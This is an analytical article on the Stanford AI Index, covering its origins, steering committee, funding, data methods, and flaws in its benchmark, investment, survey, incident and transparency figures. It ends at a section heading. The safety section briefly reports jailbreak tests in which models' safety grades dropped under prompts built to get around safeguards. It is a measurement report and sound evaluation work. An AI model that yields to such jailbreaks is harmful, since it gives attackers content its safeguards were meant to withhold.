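# The Stanford AI Index: history, methods and treatment of safety

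## What is the AI Index, and who makes it?

The AI Index is an annual report on the state of artificial intelligence. A team at the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) writes it using statistics, many of them from outside organizations, on research, the performance of AI systems, investment, jobs, education, law and public opinion. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index* page, the report's mission is to provide "unbiased, rigorously vetted, and globally sourced data" to policymakers, researchers, journalists, executives and the general public.

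The ninth and latest edition came out on April 13, 2026. In *Inside the AI Index*, an article HAI published that day, Lynch (2026) called the series "the field's most comprehensive annual snapshot". The new edition's nine chapters cover research and development, technical performance, responsible AI (the Index's heading for safety, fairness, privacy and related matters), the economy, science, medicine, education, policy and governance, and public opinion. According to jc-aiwiki, an unofficial online summary, it is 423 pages long, including the appendix. HAI also publishes the raw data behind the charts and the Global AI Vibrancy Tool, which lets readers compare 36 countries.

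Much of the report is about benchmarks and frontier models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. SWE-bench Verified is a collection of real problems from software projects, and a model's score is the share it fixes. According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), performance on it rose from 60% to nearly 100% of the human baseline (the score that people reach) in one year. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Only a few companies build such models, and three of them, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, have at various times funded the Index or had staff on its steering committee.

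### A side project of a hundred-year study

The Index grew out of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, a Stanford project. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI. According to AI100, the panel's questions were too large for a single study, so Horvitz proposed a hundred-year program. Stanford took it on in 2014, with an endowment from Eric and Mary Horvitz. Roughly every five years, AI100 recruits a new panel of experts to assess the field. The first of these panels published its report, on urban life in 2030, in September 2016.

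Grosz and Stone (2018), two of AI100's early leaders, recall in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* that the organizers had expected to spend several years shaping the project, but found within months that AI was entering daily life too quickly for that. They describe the Index as a complement to the big studies that AI100's panels produce every five years, with yearly reports to fill the gaps between them.

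Yoav Shoham, an emeritus professor of computer science at Stanford, conceived the AI Index and put together a steering committee. The other founding members were Raymond Perrault of SRI International, a nonprofit research institute; Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist then at MIT; and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI. In Stanford News' 2017 announcement, *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field*, Shoham said that people were in many ways "flying blind" when they discussed AI, because they lacked the data to judge what was going on.

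The same announcement likened the Index to gross domestic product and the S&P 500, which track the American economy and stock market. Like GDP, the Index was meant to publish the same measurements every year. But GDP and the S&P 500 each combine many observations into one number by a fixed rule, while the first AI Index, published in December 2017, had at least 18 separate measures. These included counts of academic papers, course enrollments, startups and job openings, as well as test results in speech recognition and computer vision. There was no rule for combining them, apart from an exploratory "AI Vibrancy Index" that covered a few trends in academia and industry.

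Nearly every measure in that first edition had risen. The number of active AI startups had grown 14-fold since 2000, and venture capital investment sixfold. But the data came mostly from the United States, as Shoham conceded at the time, and left out government and corporate spending. A year later, in *The AI Index 2018 Annual Report*, Shoham, Perrault and colleagues (2018) attributed the North American slant to a shortage of partners elsewhere and added more figures by country. They also gave the project a plainer mission than its present one, "to ground the conversation about AI in data".

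### Growth under HAI

The 2018 edition already carried the name of Stanford's Human-Centered AI Initiative. HAI, a research institute, opened in March 2019, according to the timeline in its annual report (Stanford HAI, 2025), and has housed the Index since. It holds that developers should design AI to "augment, not replace, people" (Stanford HAI, 2026) and that human impact should guide the technology's development. HAI's leaders have announced a plan to join with Stanford Data Science as a single institute, which Stanford HAI called its most significant structural change since its founding.

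AI100 still exists, and HAI administers it, so the same institute now produces two easily confused reports on the state of AI. AI100 published its third study, *AI Goes Mainstream*, in November 2026. According to Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026) seminar page, a panel chaired by Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, answered twelve standing questions and looked back at the 2021 panel's predictions. The study is a set of expert judgments. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists among its conclusions that military AI has become "a transformative force in active conflicts" and that the public has had little say in how companies develop AI. The Index also includes expert commentary, but it consists mainly of yearly data.

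The first three editions appeared in December of 2017, 2018 and 2019. The fourth appeared in March 2021, and later editions have also come out in spring. The list of past editions on Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017) page therefore has no 2020 report, and the 2026 report is the ninth rather than the tenth.

During the gap, the team asked more than 140 readers in government, industry and academia what they wanted. Stanford HAI's *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) says they asked for more on technical performance, more data on ethics and diversity, and better comparisons between countries. The team expanded its coverage of all three, but reported that the AI community lacked good information in several areas of ethics and diversity.

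The report grew from 68 pages before its appendix in 2018 to 176 in 2021 and 384 in 2026. The 2019 edition tracked three times as many data sets as the 2018 edition. The chapters have also changed. The 2021 report had seven, including one on diversity in AI. By 2026 that chapter was gone, though the research and development chapter still included figures on the gender gap. Science and medicine each had a new chapter. Readers therefore cannot assume that a given measure appears in all nine editions.

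### The steering committee

A steering committee of academics and industry figures leads the report, and the recommended citation lists the committee's members as authors. A small staff, headed by an editor-in-chief, works under the committee. Sha Sajadieh is editor-in-chief of the 2026 edition. Nestor Maslej, who led the 2025 edition, has stayed on as an affiliated researcher. The staff wrote the 2026 report themselves and used ChatGPT and Claude to refine and copy edit drafts.

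The committee has more than quadrupled since 2017:

| Edition | Head of the committee | Members | Companies and AI developers among members' affiliations | Lead staff member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Yoav Shoham | 4 founders | OpenAI | Calvin LeGassick |
| 2018 | Yoav Shoham | 9 | OpenAI, McKinsey | Zoe Bauer |
| 2021 | Jack Clark and Raymond Perrault | 11 | McKinsey, AI21 Labs | Daniel Zhang |
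| 2026 | Yolanda Gil and Raymond Perrault | 18 | Anthropic, Google, Salesforce, AI21 Labs, JPMorgan Chase | Sha Sajadieh |

All four founders are still on it. Perrault now co-chairs it with Yolanda Gil, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California. Brynjolfsson moved to Stanford in 2020.

Five of the committee's 18 members list a company as an affiliation. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, lists that company and the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries that does policy research. James Manyika is at Google and the University of Oxford, and Terah Lyons is at the bank JPMorgan Chase. Juan Carlos Niebles is at Stanford and the software maker Salesforce, and Shoham is at Stanford and AI21 Labs, which develops language models. All five were on the committee by 2018, but none listed their present company then. Manyika, for example, was at the McKinsey Global Institute,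 and Lyons was at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit. The committee has these company ties mainly because long-serving members took on new roles and kept their seats.

In January 2026, however, HAI announced six new members, all from universities or research organizations: Russ Altman of Stanford, Carla Brodley of Northeastern, Virginia Dignum of Umeå University in Sweden, Vipin Kumar of Minnesota, Dan Weld of the University of Washington and Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Tabassi had previously been chief AI adviser at the US standards agency NIST. John Etchemendy and Katrina Ligett left. Based on the affiliations in the 2026 report, the number of members with a company tie stayed at five while the total rose from 14 to 18.

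It is harder to tell how much any one member shapes the text. The 2026 report credits contributors to each chapter for "data, analysis, advice, and expert commentary". Manyika appears under the economy and science chapters, Niebles under technical performance, and Shoham under technical performance and research. Clark and Lyons appear under none. A developer might have most to gain from favorable coverage in the responsible AI chapter. The committee members credited there are Dignum, Gil, Perrault, Tabassi and HAI's Vanessa Parli, none of whom lists a company affiliation. That chapter's contributors also include several people from McKinsey, which supplied data. The credits do not distinguish people who drafted text from people who supplied data, or show who makes the final decision on what goes in.

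### Money and independence

Technology companies have helped fund the Index from the start. AI100, Google, Microsoft and Toutiao, a Chinese news app, funded the 2017 edition. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020), an account of a workshop that the Index held in 2019, lists a largely different group of sponsors: McKinsey, Google, OpenAI, the outsourcing company Genpact, AI21 Labs and the accounting firm PwC. McKinsey, OpenAI and AI21 Labs each also had someone on the steering committee. The paper gives Clark's affiliations as the AI Index and OpenAI.

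The current backers are less certain, because the 2026 report shows its "supporting partners" only as logos. Two unofficial summaries, jc-aiwiki and Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), list the same six: Google, OpenAI, the US National Science Foundation, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, the data company Quid and the Indian technology company Infosys. This list needs checking against the logos, because Business Data Solutions gets at least one other partner wrong. It links the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences to the medicine chapter, when it worked on the science chapter. The partner page lists no amounts, and some of the support may not be cash, since Quid also supplies data for the report.

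The introduction to the 2026 report observes that organizations with a stake in AI's success produce much of the data about it, then states that "The AI Index remains independent". HAI's fullest account of what it means by independence is *On Independence and Influence* (2019), by Etchemendy, then the institute's co-director and a member of the Index committee. Etchemendy wrote that HAI draws on federal grants, foundations, individual donors, corporate gifts and corporate research grants so as not to depend on any one source. He claimed "complete intellectual and operational independence" for the institute, said that no outside entity sets its research agenda or decides what it publishes, and referred readers to a separate fundraising policy. He also argued that technology companies should have their perspective "fairly represented" alongside their critics, since these companies will drive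 much of AI's effect on people.

This is a reasonable promise about donors, but it does not obviously cover the steering committee. A committee member who works at Anthropic or Google is not an outside entity, and a rule for that case would need to define when members step aside, for instance when the report ranks their employer's models. HAI does not appear to have published such a conflict-of-interest policy for the Index, though Stanford may well have internal rules that cover some of it. The staff have also had milder industry ties. A 2025 brochure for Stanford HAI's industry program lists Sajadieh, now the Index's editor-in-chief, as one of the program's managers.

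None of this is evidence that a sponsor or an employer has changed a figure, and parts of the 2026 report are unflattering to the companies involved. The co-chairs write that frontier labs are disclosing less and that independent tests do not always confirm what developers report. One headline finding, which a sponsor with a veto would presumably have blocked, is that developers' reporting on responsible AI benchmarks "remains spotty".

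That argument has limits, however, because influence on a report like this would more likely come through choices that nobody notices, such as which benchmarks to feature, which topics get a chapter, or whose data to accept. Outsiders can use the public data files to redraw a chart and catch an error in it, but the files don't help them assess a decision to leave a chart out.

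## How does the Index arrive at its figures?

The Index team gets most of its numbers from other organizations. The 2026 report acknowledges seven data providers: Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models; GitHub, which hosts software projects; Lightcast, which analyzes job postings; LinkedIn; McKinsey; Quid; and Zeki, which tracks AI talent. Other figures come from public leaderboards, government records, academic papers and opinion polls.

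The team also makes counts and estimates of its own. It uses software to identify AI papers and patents, asks conference organizers for attendance figures and searches legislative websites for AI laws. Some of this involves a fair amount of guesswork. To estimate the carbon emissions from training a model, for example, the team multiplies the number of chips by the training time, infers the region from where the developer's staff work, and enters the results into a public calculator. For newer chips such as the H100, it substitutes the older A100.

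### Benchmark scores and the human baseline

The team collects benchmark scores from leaderboards, public repositories and companies' own papers, blog posts and product announcements. It "assumes that company-reported results are accurate", according to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), the chapter that presents the scores. Outside tests do not always confirm these results. The assumption saves the team from having to drop many scores or rerun the tests itself, but it also means that the chapter repeats any errors the companies make.

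To put different tests on one chart, the team divides the best model's score each year by the human score on the same test. A value of 105% means the model scored 5% higher than people did. The 2026 chart shows eleven tests this way, including SWE-bench Verified, where the best result rose from 60% to nearly 100%.

A model can have a value near 100% on the chart and still leave many of the test's software problems unfixed. The chapter's timeline of model releases gives raw scores of about 76% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and 77% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from late 2025, so each left more than one problem in five unfixed. These scores are consistent with the chart only if the human baseline is well below 100%. If the baseline were 80%, for example, a raw score of 77% would appear on the chart as 96%, and the previous year's chart value of 60% would correspond to a raw score of 48%.

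Other tests in the chapter show how far the two ways of reporting can diverge. The last column below applies the Index's formula to scores that the chapter gives separately:

| Benchmark | Task | Best model | People | Model as share of human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2 | Answering questions about long documents | 57.7% | 53.7% | 107% |
| OSWorld | Carrying out tasks on a computer | 66.3% | about 72% | about 92% |
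| Video-MMMU | Learning from educational videos | 66.0% | 74.4% | 89% |
| ClockBench | Reading analog clocks | 50.1% | 90.1% | 56% |

On LongBench v2, the best model beat human experts even though it got more than 40% of the questions wrong. The experts had only 15 minutes per question and would presumably have done better with more time. A human baseline therefore depends on who took the test and under what conditions. Christopher Potts raised a similar concern at the Index's 2019 workshop. Mishra and colleagues summarize him as saying that such comparisons often underestimate human performance, and that systems that do well on a narrow task often fail when someone makes the examples slightly harder.

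The chart also shows the best score on each test, whichever model achieved it, so several lines can cross the human baseline in the same year even if no single model has exceeded it on all of those tests.

### Saturated and faulty tests

A benchmark is saturated when models score so high that it no longer separates them. Stanford HAI describes tests that their designers expected to last for years but that models saturated in months. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of an older test of general knowledge, with ten answer options per question. By early 2026, the top 15 models on it all scored between 87% and just over 91%. When scores are this close, a few bad questions can change the ranking.

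The chapter reports that the share of invalid questions in popular benchmarks ranges from 2% for a set of high school math questions to 42% for GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. These figures appear to come from a misreading of their source.

The source is *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Truong, Tu and colleagues at Stanford. The researchers built a method for finding suspicious questions, rather than estimating the share of bad questions in each benchmark. Normally, models that answer one question correctly are also more likely to answer the others correctly. If success on a question goes along with failure elsewhere, the question or its answer key may be faulty. The researchers used this signal to pick 50 suspicious questions from each of nine benchmarks, and reviewers then checked how many were faulty.

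The Index's chart gives the results as 2%, 2%, 6%, 6%, 9%, 23%, 26%, 31% and 42%. But each question in a sample of 50 counts for 2%, so 9%, 23% and 31% are impossible. The numbers are almost certainly counts of faulty questions out of 50. If so, GSM8K had 42 faulty questions, or 84%, which matches the highest rate that Truong and colleagues report.

A rate found among the most suspicious questions is weak evidence about the whole test. The paper cites an earlier estimate that about 5% of GSM8K questions are invalid, but the labels it takes from the same earlier review mark 88 of 997, or about 9%, as invalid. The researchers also checked the first 100 questions with the help of a language model and found about 30 invalid. Over 90% of those faults were in the automatic grading, which on one question accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00".

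The underlying worry is still justified. After an earlier team corrected GSM8K, the model DeepSeek-R1 moved from third-lowest to second place. The misreading occurred even though the report thanks Sanmi Koyejo, one of the paper's authors, for contributing to this chapter, so a credit does not guarantee that the contributor checked the final text.

### Comparing American and Chinese models

The report's finding that the performance gap between the United States and China has "effectively closed" is based on ratings from Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings like those in chess. In March 2026 the top American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points and the top Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The Index describes this 39-point gap as a lead of 2.7%.

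That percentage has no clear meaning, because the zero point of such a scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would not change any model's chance of beating another, but it would shrink the gap to 1.6%. The win rate is more informative. Under the standard chess formula, a 39-point lead means that users would prefer the American model about 56% of the time, so the two models were close, at least in what users liked. However, users may like a wrong answer, and Stanford HAI cites Singh and colleagues, who argue that developers can improve their rank by adapting to the platform.

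The Index counts each country's models using Epoch AI's list of notable models, which Epoch selects as influential or advanced. By this measure, companies produced over 90% of notable models in 2025, and the United States produced more top-tier models than China. Because the list includes only selected models, the drop in new entries from 2024 to 2025 does not show that developers released fewer models overall.

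The comparison between countries depends on how strictly Epoch chooses which models to count. A stricter threshold favors a country with a few very large developers over one whose developers release many smaller models. Influence is also easier to see in some places than others, so Epoch might leave out a model with many users in China but little coverage abroad. Epoch also has less and less evidence for such judgments, because developers increasingly withhold their training code, the size of their data sets and the number of parameters in their models.

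### Investment

The investment figures come from Quid, whose database covers more than 8 million companies. According to the 2026 report's appendix, Quid takes its data mainly from one commercial database, Capital IQ, and fills gaps from another, Crunchbase. It searches company descriptions and websites for "artificial intelligence", "AI", "machine learning" or "deep learning", then keeps companies that received more than $1.5 million between 2015 and 2025.

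This search can pick up a company that merely advertises its use of AI, and the appendix describes no step for separating the AI part of such a company's funding from the rest. But it leaves out deals of undisclosed value and the smallest startups.

Private investment is money that investors put into privately held companies. Total corporate investment also includes mergers and acquisitions, purchases of minority stakes, and public offerings. A startup that sells new shares to investors gets cash it can spend on research or computing, but when a larger company buys the startup, the money goes to the previous owners. One very large acquisition can therefore raise the corporate total without funding any new work. The report says that global corporate investment more than doubled in 2025, but this does not mean that spending on AI development doubled.

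In 2025 private investment was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, which gives the report's headline ratio of about 23 to 1. The report warns that private figures probably understate China's total because they leave out government guidance funds, through which the Chinese state invests in industries it wants to promote. Another $12.4 billion from these funds would lower the ratio to about 11.5 to 1, and closing the gap would take $273.5 billion.

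Private investment figures leave out American public money and what large companies in both countries spend from their own revenue, and a full comparison would also need both. The Index's separate analysis of public spending cannot fill the gap, because it covers only government contracts in Europe and the United States and American grants, with no comparable data for China. The team also changed its method for the American figures this year, because agencies had been adding AI work to older awards, which inflated the totals for past years. The new method lowers the estimated total, so these figures are not directly comparable with those in earlier editions.

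### Laws

To count national laws, the Index team worked with Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks digital regulation. An AI agent searches a fixed list of official websites across the G20 countries, using keywords in each site's language. Google's Gemini model then classifies each document as AI legislation or not. Further passes record details such as whether the law is in force, and extract quotations that support the classification. The team then reviews every law the system selects.

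That last check can remove a law that does not belong, but it cannot recover one the software missed. The method also does not cover countries outside the G20, where many governments are only now starting to write AI policy.

The team searches the final text of bills passed by American states for "artificial intelligence". It then uses a commercial tracker to add laws that do not contain the phrase, such as some on automated decisions. For federal regulations, it searches for the same phrase in the Federal Register, the government's daily record of rules and notices. The appendix mentions no further screening of these regulations, so a rule that refers to AI in passing may count as much as one devoted to it. The team screened congressional hearings more strictly, confirming that AI was the main subject of each one, which left 107 hearings with 425 witness appearances.

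Even a perfect count would give every law equal weight. A state adds one to the total whether it sets up a study group on AI or bans a type of AI system. The counts are decent evidence that legislators are paying more attention to AI, but weak evidence of how strictly they regulate it.

### Surveys

The report's figures on public opinion come from outside pollsters. One of its main findings, from a 2025 Ipsos poll, is that only 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI, the lowest share in any country surveyed. However, Japan was at 32% and Hungary at 33%, and a national poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points. The United States was near the bottom, but the poll can't reliably show that it was last.

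The same chapter includes a Pew Research Center survey from spring 2025 in which 44% of Americans trusted their country to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not. The 13-point difference from Ipsos's 31% is too large to be explained by chance alone. The pollsters asked related but different questions, and probably reached somewhat different groups of people. The Index's summary of its main findings includes only the Ipsos figure.

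Another headline figure comes from Pew's comparison of AI experts with the American public, in which 73% of experts and 23% of adults expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs. The charts in Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) show that the question covered the next 20 years. The rest of the public did not necessarily expect harm, since people could also be neutral or unsure. On a separate question about the number of jobs, 64% of the public expected fewer, while 19% of experts expected more and 33% expected little change.

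The options a survey offers can also shape the answers. In a survey by Ipsos and Google, 58% of people across 21 countries thought it more important to advance science, medicine and other fields through AI than to protect affected industries through regulation. Respondents who wanted regulation for other reasons, such as safety, had no option that fit. A 2025 survey across all 50 American states asked instead whether federal regulation would go too far or not far enough. Of its respondents, 41% chose "not far enough" and 27% chose "too far", with most of the rest unsure.

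The report's figure for business adoption, 88%, also comes from a survey. McKinsey questioned 1,993 people in 105 countries online in the summer of 2025 and weighted their answers by each country's share of the world economy. About 38% worked for organizations with over $1 billion in annual revenue, so the result is a better guide to large companies than to businesses in general.

### Combined scores

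The 2017 edition's AI Vibrancy Index combined three measures: AI papers, enrollment in AI courses and venture investment in AI startups. The team divided each by its value in 2000 and averaged the results:

Vibrancy = (papers ÷ papers in 2000 + enrollment ÷ enrollment in 2000 + investment ÷ investment in 2000) ÷ 3

Dividing by the starting value removes the units, so that papers, students and dollars can go into one average. But it also makes the result depend on the starting year. All the numbers in this example are invented:

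| Year | Papers | Enrollment | Investment | Score, base year 2000 | Score, base year 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1,000 | 100 | $100 million | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2002 | 1,000 | 100 | $25 million | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 2010 | 3,000 | 200 | $200 million | 2.33 | 4.33 |
| 2012 | 4,000 | 300 | $100 million | 2.67 | 3.67 |

Vibrancy rises between 2010 and 2012 if the base year is 2000 but falls if it is 2002, because investment in 2002 was a quarter of its 2000 level, so each later dollar counts four times as much. The choice of base year is a realistic concern because venture investment in general was unusually high in 2000, at the peak of the dot-com boom.

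The current Global AI Vibrancy Tool ranks countries instead, and some governments cite their place in its ranking. HAI plans to update the tool by the end of 2026. Any such ranking depends on which indicators its makers choose, how they put them on a common scale and how much weight they give each one.

The 2026 report's findings show how much these choices can matter. The United States leads in private investment and top-tier models, and China in publications, citations and total patents. South Korea has the most AI patents per person, while Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers per person. A ranking based on totals will favor the United States and China, while one based on rates per person could put a small country first. Neither ranking is wrong, but they measure different things, and a country's overall position may not show which one the ranking's makers meant to measure.

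### Limits the makers have named

The Index's founders saw some of these problems early. The 2017 edition conceded, in a section called "What's Missing?", that tracking only tasks with well-defined benchmarks might make progress look greater than it was. Researchers tend to build such benchmarks for tasks that are easy to score, and much useful work is hard to score. The 2026 team similarly notes that good tests remain scarce for robots and for AI systems that work with people.

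In October 2019 the Index brought more than 150 experts to Stanford to discuss measurement. Mishra and colleagues drew six open problems from the workshop: how to define AI, how to identify what drives its progress, how to use publication data, and how to measure its economic effects, its social effects and the risks of systems already in use.

The problem of definition affects nearly every chapter. Lightcast, for instance, counts a job posting as an AI job if it mentions any of more than 300 skills. The list includes machine learning and neural networks, but also "Servomotor", "Screen Reader" and "Interactive Kiosk". Lightcast added 24 skills for the 2026 edition. Such additions help keep the list current, but they make it harder to tell how much of any increase in AI jobs comes from employer demand rather than the longer list.

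Publication data have a similar problem, because a paper with authors in the United States and China counts once for each country, so national totals add up to more than the number of papers. On measuring technical progress, the workshop's participants warned that researchers who concentrate on one data set may learn to do well on it without getting better at the underlying task. They also noted that moving to harder tests, the usual remedy for saturation, breaks the long-run series that an annual index is supposed to provide.

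On risk, the workshop produced mainly questions, including which metrics could track deepfakes, surveillance and autonomous weapons.

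## What does the Index say about AI safety, and how good is its evidence?

The first two editions had no section on safety. Stanford HAI's outline of the 2017 report lists activity, technical performance, comparisons with people and expert commentary. The 2018 report by Shoham and colleagues added government initiatives but nothing on risk. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* had the first chapter on AI's wider effects, "Societal Considerations". It covered the topics in 59 documents of ethical principles, news coverage of AI ethics, and uses of AI that might further the United Nations' development goals. The chapter mostly recorded what people said about AI's risks and included little on how AI systems behaved.

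Chapters on AI ethics followed, and since 2024 the chapter has been titled "Responsible AI". One of the main findings in that year's chapter (Reuel, 2024) was that "Extreme AI risks are difficult to analyze". Reuel reasoned that present harms were tangible while existential threats remained theoretical, so it was hard to tell which claims about those threats had a scientific basis. But Reuel added that nobody could rule out such risks, and that researchers needed to monitor them as well as deal with present harms.

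The Index's 2024 definition of safety included "the potential dangers of advanced AI systems". Reuel (2025) replaced that phrase in *Responsible AI* with one about managing "safety-critical" systems, a term engineers use for things like car brakes, whose failure could injure people.

The latest version, Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), has a new framework of 14 dimensions in three layers:

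| Layer | Question it addresses | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Core function and behaviors | What should AI systems achieve? | Validity and reliability, privacy, data stewardship, fairness, transparency, explainability, human agency, environmental sustainability, factuality |
| System integrity and risk controls | How do developers and operators manage risks? | Security, safety, robustness |
| Governance, accountability and enforcement | Who is responsible, and how can people challenge a decision? | Accountability and liability, human oversight and contestability |

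The chapter defines safety as specifying how a system normally behaves and what it affects, then analyzing what could happen outside those bounds. The definition also includes having ways to detect, manage and remedy risks to people, the environment, political systems or human rights. The chapter's example is an industrial control system that falls back to manual control when it detects too many anomalies. In principle, the definition also covers a model that pursues goals its developers never intended, since that behavior would be outside the specified bounds.

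The framework is much more detailed than the evidence for it. Stanford HAI concedes that there is little data for assessing AI systems on these dimensions, and no standardized data for tracking progress on fairness, privacy and explainability.

### Incidents

The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, is a public record of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. It recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. Human editors review each submission, which makes the records more reliable but slows the work. Stanford HAI notes that the database favors English-language media and prominent cases.

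The OECD's monitor uses software to collect incidents from news in many languages. It found 435 in January 2026, more than the database recorded in all of 2025. Both counts have risen steeply, but they rely heavily on journalists, so growing press interest in AI would raise them even if AI did no more harm than before.

The counts also don't show how often AI causes harm, because they don't adjust for how much people use it. If use had doubled in 2025 while reported incidents rose 55%, reported incidents per use would have fallen by 22%. Reuel pointed out in 2024 that tracking improves as awareness grows, so earlier incidents may have gone unreported, but the 2026 chapter doesn't include this warning.

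The totals also change after publication. The 2024 edition gave 123 incidents for 2023. A year later, Reuel described the 233 incidents of 2024 as a 56.4% increase, which implies that the 2023 total had grown to 149 by then. The 2025 figure will probably grow too.

An incident can be almost anything from an embarrassing answer to a death. The 2026 chapter describes three: antisemitic posts by xAI's chatbot Grok, deepfake videos that scammers used to impersonate the Chinese actor Jin Dong, and fake websites that copied a bankrupt fabric retailer. In the last two, criminals used AI for fraud. Counting such cases together with malfunctions makes it hard to tell whether AI systems themselves are becoming less safe.

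By contrast, a survey of business leaders by the AI Index and McKinsey, with no responses from China, found that the share of organizations that had experienced an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Stanford HAI nevertheless reports an increase, because half of the affected organizations had three to five incidents in 2025, up from 30% in 2024. But the share with ten or more fell from 11% to 8%. If we use the midpoint of each range, and ten for the top group, the average barely rose, from about 4.1 incidents per affected organization in 2024 to 4.2 in 2025.

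The share of affected organizations that rated their response "good" or "excellent" did fall, from 67% to 42%. The survey doesn't contradict the incident database, which includes incidents that would not appear in a company's own records, such as a scam against an actor's fans.

### Which tests developers report

Two tables in the 2026 chapter show which benchmarks developers report for seven well-known models. One covers nine tests of general capability, such as mathematics and coding. The other covers nine tests of responsible AI, including BBQ, which looks for social bias, and StrongREJECT, which checks whether a model refuses harmful requests. Counting the ticks in each gives:

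| Model | Capability tests reported (of 9) | Responsible AI tests reported (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |

The contrast is large, at 36 ticks against 5. But it is generous to say that "almost all" developers report capability results, because three of the seven models in the table have three ticks or fewer.

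The 2025 edition had a table with the same nine responsible AI tests, and its seven models had 17 ticks in total, 12 more than the 2026 table. OpenAI accounts for 11 of the 12 lost ticks. It had two models with six ticks each in 2025, and one model with a single tick in 2026.

Between the two editions, the Index team updated its capability tests with harder ones such as FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-2, but left its responsible AI list unchanged. The tests whose dates the chapter gives are from 2021 to 2024, so a developer that had moved to newer safety tests would lose ticks. Some of the nine tests are also odd measures of responsibility. Cybench tests how well a model can hack, and WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone build weapons, so a high score on either could be a warning sign.

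Stanford HAI cautions that the gaps do not necessarily mean developers are ignoring safety, since they run internal evaluations, attack their own models to find weaknesses, and do "alignment testing". Developers publish some of this work in system cards, documents released with their models. A result in a system card gets a tick only if it comes from one of the nine tests, so a developer with an empty column may still have published safety results. The table supports a narrower complaint, that outsiders cannot compare these models on a shared set of safety tests as they can for coding or mathematics.

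### Scores on safety tests

The chapter's main safety scores come from two sets of tests. One of them, HELM Safety, is from a Stanford research center and averages a model's results on five benchmarks. These cover social bias, self-harm and abuse, harassment and misinformation, hostile conversations, and whether a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. Most models from 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1. Stanford HAI acknowledges that the tests may now be too coarse to distinguish between leading models.

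This saturation also affects capability benchmarks, but it may matter more here because an average can hide a serious weakness. A model with perfect scores on four of the tests and 0.60 on the fifth would average 0.92, well within the range of most recent models' averages.

AILuminate, from the industry group MLCommons, tests how models respond to prompts in 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime and child exploitation. It gives each model one of five grades, from "Poor" to "Excellent". Most models received "Good" or "Very Good" under normal use. Scores fell, some by a full grade or more, in a separate test of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety measures.

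The chapter's highlights say that performance dropped "across all models tested", while its text says only that "nearly every system's score" dropped. The jailbreak test was a trial version, and MLCommons replaced the models' names with numbers, so readers cannot tell whether the best-known models resisted attack better than the others.

The models were also old. The ones the chapter names as rated "Very Good" by AILuminate, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemma 2 and Phi 4, all came out in 2024, well over a year before the report. The HELM chart is more current and includes GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from November 2025. Jailbreaking is a real weakness, and the AILuminate results are decent evidence that safety measures that work in ordinary use can fail under attack. But the results are a poor guide to how often that happens with the models people use now.

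### Transparency

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about how their models are built, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Stanford HAI's headline was that AI companies "grew less transparent this year".

Part of the fall comes from a change in which developers were scored. The 2025 edition included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, and all three scored below average. Without them the 2025 average would be about 46, still far below 58. The criteria also changed. The 2025 chart has categories for data acquisition, usage data and monitoring after release that are not in the older set, which the chapter still lists in a footnote. A developer could therefore lose points without disclosing any less.

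Six developers appear in both the 2023 scores, which Reuel reported, and those for 2025:

| Developer | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 31 |
| Average | 36 | 43 |

As a group they scored higher in 2025 than two years earlier, even though OpenAI's and Meta's scores fell sharply. The criteria changed, so these scores are not directly comparable either, but they do suggest that AI companies' scores did not all move in the same direction.

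The chapter probably misreports the scores from its other measure of disclosure, the Openness Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Stanford HAI describes most scores as between 2 and 16 out of 100. The top score of 16 went to K2 Think and Olmo 3, the only two models with any points for disclosing their pre-training data. That would be a strangely low score for the most open models. The numbers are more likely raw points out of 18, in which case Olmo 3 scored about 89 out of 100.

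### Does improving one dimension harm the others?

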